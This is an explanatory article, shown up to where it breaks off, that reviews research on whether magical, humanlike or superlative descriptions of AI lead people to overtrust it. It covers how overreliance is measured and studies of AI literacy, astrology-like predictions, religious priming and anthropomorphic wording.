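# Does describing AI as magical, humanlike or superior make people overtrust it?

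## How overtrust is defined and measured

Overtrust in artificial intelligence (AI) is trust that exceeds what a system's performance warrants. For example, a person who expects a translation program never to make a mistake overtrusts it if it garbles one sentence in twenty. Critics of the way companies and journalists present AI argue that the presentation leads people to overtrust it, and they object especially to wording that makes AI sound magical, humanlike or superior.

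Magical framing presents AI as mysterious or miraculous, as when a photo app offers a "magic" button for removing strangers from photos. Anthropomorphic description gives a system human traits, as when a shop writes that its chatbot "knows" a customer's order and "decides" on refunds. Superlative framing presents a system as expert, superhuman or better than the alternatives, as in an advertisement for tax software that "beats any accountant". In each case, the same software could be described plainly. Giving a chatbot a human voice or a warm tone is humanlike design, which is separate because it changes how the system behaves as well as how people describe it.

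### From wording to behaviour

Whether such wording causes overtrust depends on a chain of steps, which the tax software example illustrates. A customer reads the advertisement and believes that the program is better than an accountant. When asked, she rates her trust in it at 6 out of 7. She then enters a deduction that the program suggests, which is reliance, and doesn't notice that the deduction does not apply to her, which is a failure of error detection. When a friend who is a bookkeeper objects, she sets aside her own doubts and sides with the program. This is deference, which means giving up one's own judgment or decision in favour of the system's.

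Each step can fail even if the previous one holds. Readers discount advertisements, so a description may not change what they believe about AI. A belief about AI may also have little to do with how well it performs. For example, someone who sees AI as magical may want to play with it without expecting it to get a tax return right. A customer who trusts the program may still check every line because a mistake would cost her money.

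The best-documented gap is between stated trust and reliance. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, participants who trusted the system more also followed its advice more, with a correlation of 0.425. Trust therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in how far people followed the advice. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), an essay on research into explainable AI, lists workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task among the other influences on reliance. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) cited made-up facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics as reasons to distrust AI, but still relied on it heavily.

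A chatbot's manner can also affect people's attitudes without detectably affecting their decisions. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports an experiment in which 407 people in Britain decided whether to approve a fictional flood-protection budget that experts recommended. They then talked to a chatbot that argued against the experts, and decided again. The researchers varied the chatbot's manner and recorded changes in participants' votes and in their confidence in the experts, on a scale from 0 to 100. A warm tone, or explanations tailored to the participant's background, each weakened the chatbot's effect on confidence by about 7 points when used alone. Neither had a detectable effect on the votes. In every version, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget went on to reject it. The votes could not have been inferred from the confidence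 scores. A small effect on behaviour remains possible, because a few points of confidence may be too little to change a yes-or-no vote.

The flood scenario was designed to have no correct answer. Many people deferred to a chatbot over experts when they voted, but their votes cannot be evidence of overreliance because there was no wrong answer for them to accept.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

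Trust is a person's belief that a system will perform well, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with the system's output, usually measured by whether they accept or follow it. Overreliance is accepting output that is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance strictly as behaviour and includes handing over a task that the person should have kept. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking, can lead to overreliance, and the European Union's AI Act names this bias in its rules on human oversight. People may also overrely on a system without much trusting it, for example by accepting a wrong answer because they are in a hurry.

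Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's actual reliability on the task. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) draws the idea partly from a 2004 paper by the human-factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See. If a system gets 80 of 100 questions right, a well-calibrated user expects about 80 right answers. A user who expects 95 overtrusts the system, and one who expects 60 trusts it too little. Ordinary trust questionnaires can rarely be used to make this comparison. A score of 5 on a 7-point scale doesn't correspond to a particular number of right answers, so a rise from 4 to 5 could mean that users have started to overtrust the system or that they have stopped trusting it too little.

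Researchers disagree about which cases of reliance to count as excessive. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three schemes. Ten of the studies used a scheme that counts a user as over-relying if they first answer a question wrongly, then see wrong advice and keep their wrong answer. Another ten used a scheme that leaves this case out because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, nobody can infer reliance when the user's first answer already matches the advice. Under that stricter scheme, a user over-relies only by abandoning a right answer for the AI's wrong one. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) uses a related measure that compares the advice with the answer the person would have reached alone.

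Percentages of "overreliance" from different experiments are therefore not always comparable. A drawback of the stricter rule is that experimenters must ask participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's, and committing to an answer may make people less willing to change it.

### The four measures

The formulas below apply to the simplest case, in which a user sees an AI's answer and either accepts or rejects it. H is the share of right answers the user accepts, and F is the share of wrong answers the user accepts.

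F = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers shown

1 − H = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers shown

F is the rate of overreliance, and 1 − H is the rate of underreliance. A change in F has two possible causes. The user may have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or may have become readier to accept anything. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with decisions under uncertainty, has a separate measure for each. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, adapted their approach to the taking of advice, with these formulas:

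d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The theory assumes that each answer seems more or less sound to the user, and that the user accepts any answer that seems sound enough to pass a certain threshold. Right answers seem sounder on average, though some wrong answers seem sounder than some right ones.

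Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the average impression from right answers and the average impression from wrong ones, in standard deviations. At zero, the user accepts both equally often. The acceptance threshold, c, is how favorable an impression must be for the user to accept an answer, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. It is negative when the user accepts readily and positive when the user holds back. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar distinction. It defines reliance as the probability of following the AI's recommendation and treats difficulty in telling good advice from bad as a separate source of loss.

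Some researchers define a hit as an error caught, as in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which reverses the sign of the published c but leaves d′ unchanged. A separate problem can arise when a test contains few errors, because z is infinite at 0 and 1. If a user accepts all five wrong answers in a test, F is 1 and neither d′ nor c can be calculated. The standard correction adds one half to the number accepted and one to the total, which turns 5/5 into 5.5/6, or about 0.92.

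### A worked example

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. One group of users reads a plain description of the system, while another reads that it outperforms human experts.

| | Plain description | Superlative description |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (H) | 75% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted (F) | 40% | 60% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.93 | 1.03 |
| Acceptance threshold (c) | −0.21 | −0.77 |
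| User accuracy if the AI gets 80 of 100 right | 72% | 80% |
| User accuracy if the AI gets 50 of 100 right | 67.5% | 65% |

For the plain group, z(0.75) is 0.674 and z(0.40) is −0.253. Subtracting the second from the first gives a d′ of 0.93, and multiplying their sum by −0.5 gives a c of −0.21. The other column uses the same calculation.

Overreliance rises by half, from accepting 40% of wrong answers to accepting 60%. Discrimination, measured by d′, barely changes. The difference between the groups is smaller than the 0.13 change in d′ that would result if a plain-group user accepted one more of the 20 wrong answers. Nearly all of the change is in the threshold. The superlative description made people more willing to accept answers, but they could still tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as before.

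Yet they do better. On a yes-or-no question, a user who rejects a wrong answer arrives at the right one. The plain group accepts 60 of the 80 right answers and rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones, for a total of 72. The superlative group accepts 72 and rejects 8, for a total of 80. (They would also have scored 80 by accepting everything unread.)

If the AI is right on only 50 of the 100 questions, and users accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, the superlative description lowers users' accuracy from 67.5% to 65%. With this shift in acceptance rates, the description helps users when the AI is right more than about 57% of the time and hurts them when it is right less often.

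Accuracy also treats all mistakes as equally harmful, which they seldom are. In the 80% case, the superlative description leads users to accept 12 more right answers and 4 more errors. If accepting an error does more than three times as much harm as rejecting a right answer, as it might with a drug dose, users are worse off despite their higher score. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* defines overreliance as a threshold that is too lenient for the stakes. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the best threshold for the 80% system is a c of about −1.4. Both groups are stricter than that, so neither over-relies on the system by this definition.

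Real users are often reluctant to accept AI advice. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks that ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it correctly contradicted a person's own view, people adopted its answer in only 34% of cases. When it contradicted them and was wrong, they kept their own right answer in 80% of cases. Those rates imply a c of about +0.6 on contested answers, which indicates a clear reluctance to accept the AI's answer. In the hotel-review task, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people were right 51% of the time, which is close to chance. Taking more of its advice would have raised their accuracy, so wording that increased acceptance would have helped them, even if that wording was dishonest.

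### What a test of overtrust needs

A test of overtrust needs AI output with known errors, and it has to score people separately on the correct and incorrect output. In an experiment reported in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six factual questions with a chatbot that was right on three and wrong on three. One standard deviation more general trust in chatbots was associated with about 1.7 times the odds of a correct answer when the chatbot was right, and about 0.7 times the odds when it was wrong. When all six questions were pooled, the two effects cancelled out and trust appeared to make no difference.

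Questions that chatbots are known to answer wrongly are getting harder to find. The same team had planned to take its questions from a public collection that chatbots had answered badly, but newer models answered most of them correctly. The researchers therefore wrote five of the six questions themselves and decided in advance which answers would be wrong. Experiments of this kind overstate how often users meet errors. Half the answers in this one were wrong, which made suspicion far more useful than it is with a system that seldom fails.

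The other requirement is a comparison group that sees the same output under a different description. In the worked example, users accepted 60% of the wrong answers after reading the superlative description and 40% after reading the plain one, so the wording accounts for 20 points. Without the plain group, researchers might attribute the full 60% to the wording. Random assignment also resolves much of the dispute about counting. Some people accept an answer because they already held the same view, but they are about equally common in both groups, so they cannot explain a difference between the groups.

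A rise in questionnaire trust meets neither requirement, because it includes no error rate and no record of what people went on to do. The timing of the questionnaire also matters. In the flood-budget experiment, people rated their trust after they had decided, so the decision may have influenced the rating. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) avoids this by asking for a rating at the end of each problem and then recording whether the user switches to the AI's answer on the next one. That design tests the link from trust to reliance, but testing the effect of framing would require a second group given a different description of the AI.

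### Reading overreliance from behaviour

In an experiment, researchers can record whether a person accepts or rejects an answer, but people rarely make such a clear choice when talking with a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people prompt, refine and borrow text over many turns, that a reply may be partly right, and that a request for career advice has no single correct answer. They suggest measuring how much of the chatbot's text remains in the user's final version, whether the user opens the sources, and how reliance varies with correctness when researchers have planted errors.

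In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of overreliance in people's mouse and keyboard activity during tasks. They recruited 77 people from two universities for three tasks: ranking the usefulness of items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarising a 700-word science article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen. Participants used a chatbot in which the researchers had planted plausible errors, 11 for the article task and 20 for the travel task. For those two tasks, the overreliance score was the share of planted errors that remained in the finished work. For the ranking task, it was how much further a participant's ranking was from an expert ranking with the chatbot than without it.

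A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. The team cut the logs into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, grouped similar stretches by computer, and checked which groups came from people with high or low scores. Five patterns emerged:

- In the travel task, people with high scores pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and left the text as it was. People with low scores pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the result.
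- Only people with low or middling scores began by reading the task closely before turning to the chatbot.
- In the ranking task, people with high scores went back to the chatbot for each item, while people with low scores read its reply once and then ranked the items themselves.
- In the article task, high scores went with fast scrolling and copying in bulk, and low scores with small corrections to particular phrases.
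- Some people with high scores paused, questioned the chatbot, and then gave in. One reported telling it why they disagreed, "and it convinced me."

The last pattern shows that people can doubt an AI's output without properly checking it. These participants suspected that something was wrong, but they questioned the AI that had made the error, and the researchers had instructed it to stand by its mistakes.

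The patterns are correlations, and time pressure could produce several of them. The researchers limited each task to 15 minutes so that participants would need the chatbot's help, and told them to use it. Liu and colleagues also say they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance from behaviour. They did not vary how they described the chatbot, so the study does not show whether a boastful or humanlike description would make people paste more and read less.

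Logs from ordinary use would be more natural, but they don't contain planted errors. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that records of real chatbot conversations include what users write next, but largely not what they privately believe or later decide. A user who replies "thanks" may have accepted a wrong answer, or may have then checked it elsewhere.

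## Seeing AI as magical and wanting to use it

Critics of describing AI as magical are concerned about blame as well as trust. In *Enchanted Determinism*, Campolo and Crawford (2020) examine how people talk about deep learning, the method behind most current AI, in which a program learns patterns from large amounts of data instead of following rules that programmers wrote. They find that people tend to claim both that deep learning is more accurate than humans, detecting things about a person's identity, emotions or character that nobody else could, and that even experts can't fully explain how it reaches its results. Campolo and Crawford call this combination "enchanted determinism" and argue that it shields the makers of AI from responsibility for what their systems do.

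Suppose a court uses software to predict which defendants will commit another crime. If the maker advertises it as more accurate than any judge, the court has a reason to follow its scores. If the maker also says that nobody can explain how it produces them, a defendant has nothing specific to dispute, and the maker can deny having chosen the outcome.

The argument draws on the sociologist Max Weber, who thought modern life had become disenchanted, meaning that people no longer believed in mysterious forces and expected to master everything by calculation. Deep learning is calculation, yet its results puzzle the people who build it, and people again use the language of magic. Campolo and Crawford distinguish enchanted determinism from ordinary hype, which hides a product's failings. Enchanted determinism arises when a system succeeds, at least by its engineers' narrow criteria.

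Companies use the word "magic" in product names. Google's photo software has a Magic Eraser, and the design company Canva sells its AI tools as Magic Studio. Researchers also use such language, but often to criticize the field or admit that they don't understand why a method works. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called deep learning "still a kind of magic" because nobody knew why it worked so well on images and speech. François Chollet, then at Google, described the improvised tuning of learning algorithms as "folklore and magic spells". His colleague Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had used the same comparison in 1965 to attack the whole field of AI.

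An advertiser who calls a product magic promises that it will work. Russell was saying that nobody could explain why it works, which might equally make a listener more careful. Campolo and Crawford treat both uses as one discourse and support their thesis with quotations and case studies, such as an attempt to infer people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. This is good evidence of how people talk about AI, but not of how their listeners react. The claim about responsibility could also be true even if talk of magic never led any user to accept a wrong answer.

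### AI literacy and receptivity

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies, which mostly found that people who know less about AI are keener to use it. The researchers had first polled people on what they expected. In four polls, between 64% and 74% of respondents thought those who know the most about AI would be the keenest to use it. All 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers who know more about AI.

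The researchers measured AI literacy, meaning objective knowledge about AI, with two multiple-choice tests. One has 25 questions on where AI operates, how it works, how to use it well and what the law requires. The other has 17 questions, one for each competency on an academic list, which the researchers chose from questions written by Claude and ChatGPT. They measured AI receptivity, meaning willingness to use AI or to have it do a task, differently from study to study.

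In Study 2, 234 undergraduates took the longer test, saw a report that ChatGPT had written, and said how they would use such a tool for four writing assignments, including a poem about falling in love in Venice and a report on the origins of the First World War. They chose from five options, ranging from not using the tool to submitting its text as written. Students with lower test scores said they would hand over more of the work.

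Study 4 asked 1,006 people, chosen to represent the US population, whether they would prefer a human or an AI algorithm to do five tasks, such as writing a business plan or coming up with a funny story. Study 5 asked 1,000 people how much they agreed with four general statements, such as that AI products make their lives easier. In both studies, people with lower AI literacy were more receptive to AI.

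Of these studies, only Study 7 tested the researchers' explanation with a randomized experiment. The researchers assigned 1,006 people to one of two lists of ten tasks. Both lists covered the same fields, but the tasks on one seem to need distinctly human qualities and those on the other don't. In journalism, for instance, one group considered an opinion piece and the other considered fact-checking. People with lower literacy were again more open to AI for the humanlike tasks, but the link reversed for the other tasks.

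| Study | Participants | Measure of receptivity | Change per extra right answer | Change per standard deviation of literacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 234 students | Use of AI for assignments, 1 to 5 | −0.05 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 401 online workers | Reported use in the past six months, 1 to 5 | −0.09 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 1,006 US adults | Preference for AI over a human, 1 to 7 | −0.10 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | Agreement with statements favourable to AI, 1 to 7 | −0.04 | −0.1 |
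| 7, humanlike tasks | About half of 1,006 panel members | Preference for AI over a human, 1 to 7 | −0.12 | −0.4 |
| 7, other tasks | The other half | Preference for AI over a human, 1 to 7 | +0.08 | +0.2 |

The last column adjusts for the different spread of scores in each study and shows that the link is real but modest. Literacy accounts for about 10% of the variation in receptivity in Study 4, about 5% in Study 2, and only half a percent in Study 5.

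Study 1 compared 27 countries and found a link in the same direction. When a country's AI talent score was twice as high, the average share of people who agreed with the four statements from Study 5 was about 6 percentage points lower, or closer to 4 points lower after adjusting for income, education and life expectancy. The link also held for one statement when analyzed on its own, which was about trusting companies that use AI as much as other companies. This is the closest the seven studies come to measuring trust. However, the talent score covers things like job titles and coursework across a whole country, so it can't show whether the people who trust these companies are the ones who know little about AI.

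### The role of magic

Tully and colleagues attribute the link to people's impression that AI is magical. People who don't know how a program can rate jokes may think it has a sense of humour, which would be astonishing in a machine. They will be less impressed if they know that it matches patterns in old jokes. The researchers compare this to learning how a magic trick works.

To test the idea, they asked participants in Study 4 to rate their agreement with seven statements, including "Artificial intelligence seems magical" and "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". For each additional correct answer on the literacy test, agreement was 0.09 points lower on a scale from 1 to 7. In Study 5 they added four statements about awe, such as "I have goosebumps and gasp", and people with lower literacy also agreed more with those.

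Some of the statements are ambiguous. A participant who agrees that AI seems "to conjure answers out of thin air" may be marvelling at it or complaining that it makes things up. The Study 4 list also included a statement that AI seems irrational, which sounds more like criticism than praise. The researchers dropped it in Study 5 because it fitted the idea of AI as magical less well.

They then carried out a mediation analysis, which is a way of estimating how much of the link between two things runs through a third. It splits the total link between literacy and receptivity into a direct part and an indirect part:

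total = direct + (a × b)

Here a is the change in perceived magic for each additional right answer. The other term, b, is the change in receptivity for each additional point of perceived magic, among people with the same literacy. In Study 4 the total was −0.10 and a was −0.09. The 95% confidence interval for the indirect part, a × b, ran from −0.03 to −0.01. At the middle of that interval the sum is roughly:

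−0.10 = −0.08 + (−0.09 × 0.22)

By this estimate, perceptions of magic account for about a fifth of the link, and the interval runs from about a tenth to three-tenths. In Study 4, most of the link remains when people with the same impression of magic are compared, so something else must account for most of it, although Tully and colleagues write that perceptions of magic explain the link.

In Study 5, the effect of literacy on receptivity through magic and then awe was about as large as the whole link of −0.04, with an interval of −0.05 to −0.02. Its share of the link means less there, because other influences worked in the opposite direction and made the total small. For example, people with lower literacy feared AI more, which should have made them less receptive.

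Mediation analysis also can't establish the direction of cause. It would give the same result if people who already liked AI were more likely to call it magical. Tully and colleagues measured perceived magic but never manipulated it. They acknowledge the limits of mediation, and partly for that reason they tested whether the link depended on the kind of task. The reversal in Study 7 fits their account, since fact-checking is less likely than opinion writing to seem magical. But people with lower literacy may differ in other ways that matter for creative work and not for fact-checking. For instance, they may care less whether a person wrote the column they are reading.

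Inattentive participants could also produce part of the pattern. Someone who clicks without reading will do badly on a literacy test and will tend to land near the middle of every rating scale. If attentive people mostly prefer a human and mostly deny that AI is magical, inattentive people will seem more receptive to AI and more likely to see it as magical. The researchers screened for inattention with simple test questions, but these do not catch everyone. In Study 2, 42% of the students failed the check, and failure was related to literacy scores. The main result remained significant without those students, so inattention can't fully explain it.

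### Receptive to what?

The table shows that some people were more receptive to AI than others, but not that anyone preferred it to a human. On the scale from 1 to 7, a score of 4 meant no preference between the two. If people with low literacy averaged 3.4 and people with high literacy averaged 2.5, the low-literacy group would be more receptive to AI but would still prefer a human on average. That gap is about as large as the one Study 4 implies between people one standard deviation below and above the mean for literacy.

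Study 3 gives more definite evidence about use. Participants reported how often over six months they had used five kinds of AI tool, including image generators and writing assistants, with 1 for "never" and 2 for "once or twice". The published regression predicts a score of about 1.8 for a person of average AI literacy, 2.0 for someone one standard deviation below average and 1.5 for someone one standard deviation above. The people with lower AI literacy, who were more receptive to AI, had therefore tried each kind of tool about once or twice. Lower literacy predicted more use even after the researchers adjusted for general knowledge, desire for autonomy and openness to new technology.

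None of this shows overtrust, but Study 5 also asked participants to rate how capable AI was of seven tasks, including composing a song, writing a news article and piloting a plane. People with lower AI literacy rated it as less capable. Study 6 covered 26 tasks and found the usual link between lower literacy and wanting to use AI. In a follow-up to that study, people with lower literacy again did not think AI was more capable, and they thought it was less ethical.

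The people who found AI most magical tended to be those with lower literacy, who expected less of it and feared it more. This fits poorly with the critics' simplest story, in which talk of magic leads people to use AI by making them overestimate what it can do. The interest of people with lower literacy seems more like attraction to a spectacle.

None of the seven studies could detect overreliance either. Participants chose among tasks, described their habits or agreed with statements, but nobody had to judge whether an AI's answer was right. Study 2 came closest, because participants could say they would submit AI text as written, without checking it. But they were only stating what they would do with imaginary homework. That option was also the top of a scale, and the next step down was to let the AI write the assignment and then check the facts, so a higher average could mean more use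 with just as much checking.

The link also depended on the kind of task. It was strongest for work that seems to call for human feeling or taste, such as writing an editorial, and in Study 6 it was weaker for tasks that people considered objective. Overreliance is clearest where answers are right or wrong, as in fact-checking. On such tasks in Study 7, better-informed people were more willing to use AI than less-informed people.

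The researchers advise companies selling to people with low AI literacy to promote "an aura of magic" by emphasising how a product emulates human traits, although they add that nobody should exploit these customers. They also warn that explaining AI to the public may reduce its appeal, which matters for laws that promote AI literacy. Both suggestions go beyond the data, because the studies compared people who already differed in knowledge. Tully and colleagues did not teach anyone about AI or show anyone an advertisement that presented it as magical.

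### Belief in made-up predictions

An experiment on AI and astrology comes closer to measuring overtrust, because its participants judged predictions that the researchers had made up. Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, had 238 people fill in sham astrology and personality assessments and play a simulated investment game. The participants then read predictions about their future investing that supposedly came from AI, from astrology and from personality psychology. A random half read positive predictions and the other half read negative ones. Everyone rated how valid, reliable, useful and personal each prediction was.

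Participants put a good deal of confidence in these predictions, which deserved none. The statistical model estimates that a woman with a bachelor's degree who received good news, the reference case, would rate the AI prediction's validity at 5.1 out of 7. Ratings for astrology were about 0.7 points lower, and those for personality psychology were about the same as for AI. Bad news lowered ratings by 1.2 points whatever its source, a larger difference than the one between AI and astrology. It would bring the reference participant's rating of the AI prediction down to 3.9, just below the middle of the scale.

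People who believed the astrology prediction also tended to believe the one from AI, as did people who scored high on a questionnaire about paranormal beliefs. Scoring one standard deviation higher on that questionnaire was associated with rating the AI prediction about 0.4 points more valid. Lee and colleagues call this "rational superstition", meaning faith in technology that resembles faith in the supernatural. They had expected analytic thinkers to distinguish between AI and astrology, but found no clear evidence that thinking style or self-rated familiarity with each source mattered. This is compatible with the findings of Tully and colleagues, who tested people's knowledge instead of asking them to rate it.

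These correlations could also arise because some people give high ratings to whatever they are shown, which would make them appear to believe in AI, astrology and personality tests alike. Belief in the personality prediction predicted belief in the AI prediction more strongly (coefficient 0.46) than belief in astrology did (0.31). That suggests a general readiness to believe flattering or vague statements about oneself, more than a mystical view of AI. A favourable attitude to AI was also about as strongly associated with perceived validity as paranormal belief was.

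Lee and colleagues nevertheless write that users may trust AI because of how it is described, and they recommend clear, objective language. But in their experiment, they randomly varied whether the news was good or bad, not whether the AI was described in mystical or plain terms. Participants gave ratings and did not have to decide whether to invest based on a prediction.

### Thinking about God

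*Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) reports eight experiments, with 2,462 people, on whether thinking about God affects how people choose between human and AI advice. In one, half the participants first wrote about what God meant to them. In another, the researchers played either religious or secular music in a dental clinic's waiting room. People who had God in mind were more willing to consider AI recommendations about food, mutual funds and dental procedures, among other things.

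Thinking about God weakened people's usual preference for human advice but did not make them prefer AI. In *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, an article from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, Keisha Cutright said the preference became "probably closer to 50/50 in many situations". She suggested that businesses could use "subtle reminders of the smallness of mankind" to make customers more open to AI, which resembles the aura of magic that Tully and colleagues proposed.

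Karataş and Cutright's proposed explanation, however, is that thinking about God made people feel small, which reminded them that humans are fallible, so they relied less on human advisers. This explanation has little to do with AI seeming magical. They also tested whether people link God and AI because both seem mysterious, and their data did not support this link. So even at face value, the experiments count somewhat against the idea that people follow AI because it seems mysterious.

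The finding that thinking about God makes people more accepting of AI in decision-making may not be reliable. In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) repeated the original paper's five online experiments, following the original procedures closely. FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, lists the attempt as failed in its replication atlas entry for the original paper, *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*. The effect was not statistically different from zero. The first four correlations were 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00, and even a correlation of 0.03 accounts for less than a tenth of one percent of the variation in people's choices.

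Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments and could not explain why the effect had disappeared. In *Reply to Moore et al*, Karataş and Cutright (2024) suggested that the effect might depend on whether participants properly carried out the task meant to bring God to mind, and on what they already thought of AI. Either suggestion might be right, but an effect that depends on such conditions would be a poor guide to how ordinary customers respond to an advertisement.

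Two further studies in Japan, with 168 and 120 participants, supported half of the proposed mechanism. According to *How Thinking About God Transforms Self Recognition and AI Preferences Among Christians*, writing about God made people feel smaller but did not change their view of human imperfection or their preferences about AI, which the researchers measured with AI-generated art and investment decisions. The samples were small, so they could have missed a modest effect. *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* reports two attempts, with 1,104 people in all, to replicate another claimed effect of reminders of God, that they make people take more risks. Neither reproduced the results of the original article, which had reported nine successful studies.

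Religious people may still be more open to AI for reasons unrelated to momentary reminders. Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, surveyed 695 people in the United States and found that the more religious ones sought moral advice from chatbots more often. Their mediation analysis linked this mainly to religious people seeking moral advice more often from many sources, including ones with no connection to religion or AI. The researchers had also considered that chatbots might seem godlike, since they are always available and appear to know everything, but the authority that people attributed to chatbots on moral questions played a secondary part.

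These surveys rely on what people say they do, and the mediation analysis, like the one on magic, can't show which came first. Moral questions also seldom have an agreed right answer, so following advice on them isn't necessarily overreliance.

### What a direct test would look like

None of this work randomly assigned people to read either a magical or a plain description of the same AI system and then recorded how many of its errors they accepted. Campolo and Crawford analysed language without measuring its effect on users. Tully and colleagues measured how magical AI seemed to people but didn't vary how it was described, and the experiments on God changed only what people were thinking about, not what they read about AI.

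The final study in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, an experiment on religious belief, used part of that design. It randomly assigned 1,400 people to read about advances either in AI or in other sciences. The researchers wanted to know whether people see AI, like God, as operating outside the laws of nature. They chose not to nudge participants to think of automation as godlike, because that could have interfered with their main measure, religious conviction. A study of overtrust would use such a nudge and measure what people did with the AI's answers.

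The description would have to present the AI as magical without also presenting it as superior. Readers could take "It works like magic" as a promise of high accuracy, and if they then accepted more errors, nobody could tell whether the mystery or the promise was responsible. One solution is to give every group the same accurate figure for how often the system is right, and to vary only whether the rest of the text presents its workings as a wonder or explains them in ordinary terms. The groups should also include people with high and low AI literacy, since Tully and colleagues' account implies that a magical description will have less effect on people who understand how AI works.

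Such a test should record both whether people consult the AI and what they do with its answers, because describing AI as magical could plausibly change the first without changing the second. Suppose that 1,000 people each face one question. The AI gives wrong answers to 20% of those who consult it, and users accept 40% of the wrong answers they see. If 500 people consult it, 100 see a wrong answer and 40 accept it. If a magical description raises the number who consult it to 600 and the rates stay the same, 48 people accept a wrong answer.

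Users now accept a fifth more errors in total, although each user is as careful as before. An experiment that showed everyone the AI's answer would not detect this increase, because it would measure only the 40%. The extra 100 users would also see about 80 right answers, so whether they ended up better off would depend on how many of them would have got the question right without help.

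## Describing AI in human terms

Researchers have tested humanlike descriptions of AI more directly than magical ones. In several experiments, they randomly assigned people to humanlike or plain descriptions and compared their responses. Humanlike descriptions can change what people believe AI is, but the researchers found little sign that such descriptions make people trust AI more or accept more of its answers.

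### The argument against humanlike words

In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) argue that humanlike language oversells AI systems and promotes misplaced trust and overreliance. The argument depends on what a word implies beyond its immediate use. If a newspaper writes that a chatbot "knows" tax law, readers may assume that it will notice when a client's case is unusual, as an accountant would. Words for failure can also mislead, since saying that software "ignores" an instruction suggests that it could have paid attention.

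Bender and Inie also object to sentences that present software as acting, such as "ChatGPT helps the students", because they hide the people who build and use it. Words for conversation, such as "told" and "lied", imply that a system intends to communicate. Bender and Inie recommend writing about what people use a system to do, and calling it "good for" a task instead of "good at" it.

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised researchers for naming a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND". He advised them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, imitate human language so well that people easily see them as more human than they are. Shanahan (2024) warned in *Talking About Large Language Models* that words such as "knows" strengthen this tendency.

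Some words that describe AI in human terms also have a technical meaning. The philosophers Travis LaCroix and Fintan Mallory and the AI researcher Sasha Luccioni discuss "hallucination" and "agent" in a 2026 paper whose abstract appeared on Language Log, a linguistics blog. They argue that such terms carry both a narrow technical sense and a broader human one. A company could benefit from the human sense in its advertising, then say it meant the technical one when challenged.

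How often people see these words also matters. In *Anthropomorphizing Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Jeanine Aune and three colleagues studied verbs such as "knows" in news writing about AI and ChatGPT. According to SciTechDaily, a science news site, they suggested that later research examine whether "infrequent usage has an outsized effect" on how people think about AI. If these verbs are rare in the news, either each use must have a strong effect or people must get the idea that AI is humanlike elsewhere, such as from advertisements or chatbots that call themselves "I".

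Any count of humanlike descriptions of AI depends on what qualifies as humanlike. Bender and Inie object to the sentence "AI systems need more and more power every year", but people also say that a car needs petrol without concluding that it has desires.

### Choosing between two products

Bender and Inie had already helped to run what they believed was the first direct test. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, invented 16 products and arranged them in eight pairs of the same kind, such as two drones or two tutoring apps. They wrote a humanlike and a plain description of each, in fewer than 80 words. The humanlike versions used four kinds of wording:

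- words for thinking, such as "know", "believe" and "decide"
- words for independent action, such as "monitor" and "choose"
- biological metaphors, such as "neurons"
- words for conversation, such as "ask" and "tell"

The 954 participants saw one randomly chosen product from each pair in its humanlike version and the other in its plain version. Some chose the product they would be more likely to trust for their own use, some chose the one they thought would give better output for its users, and some answered both questions.

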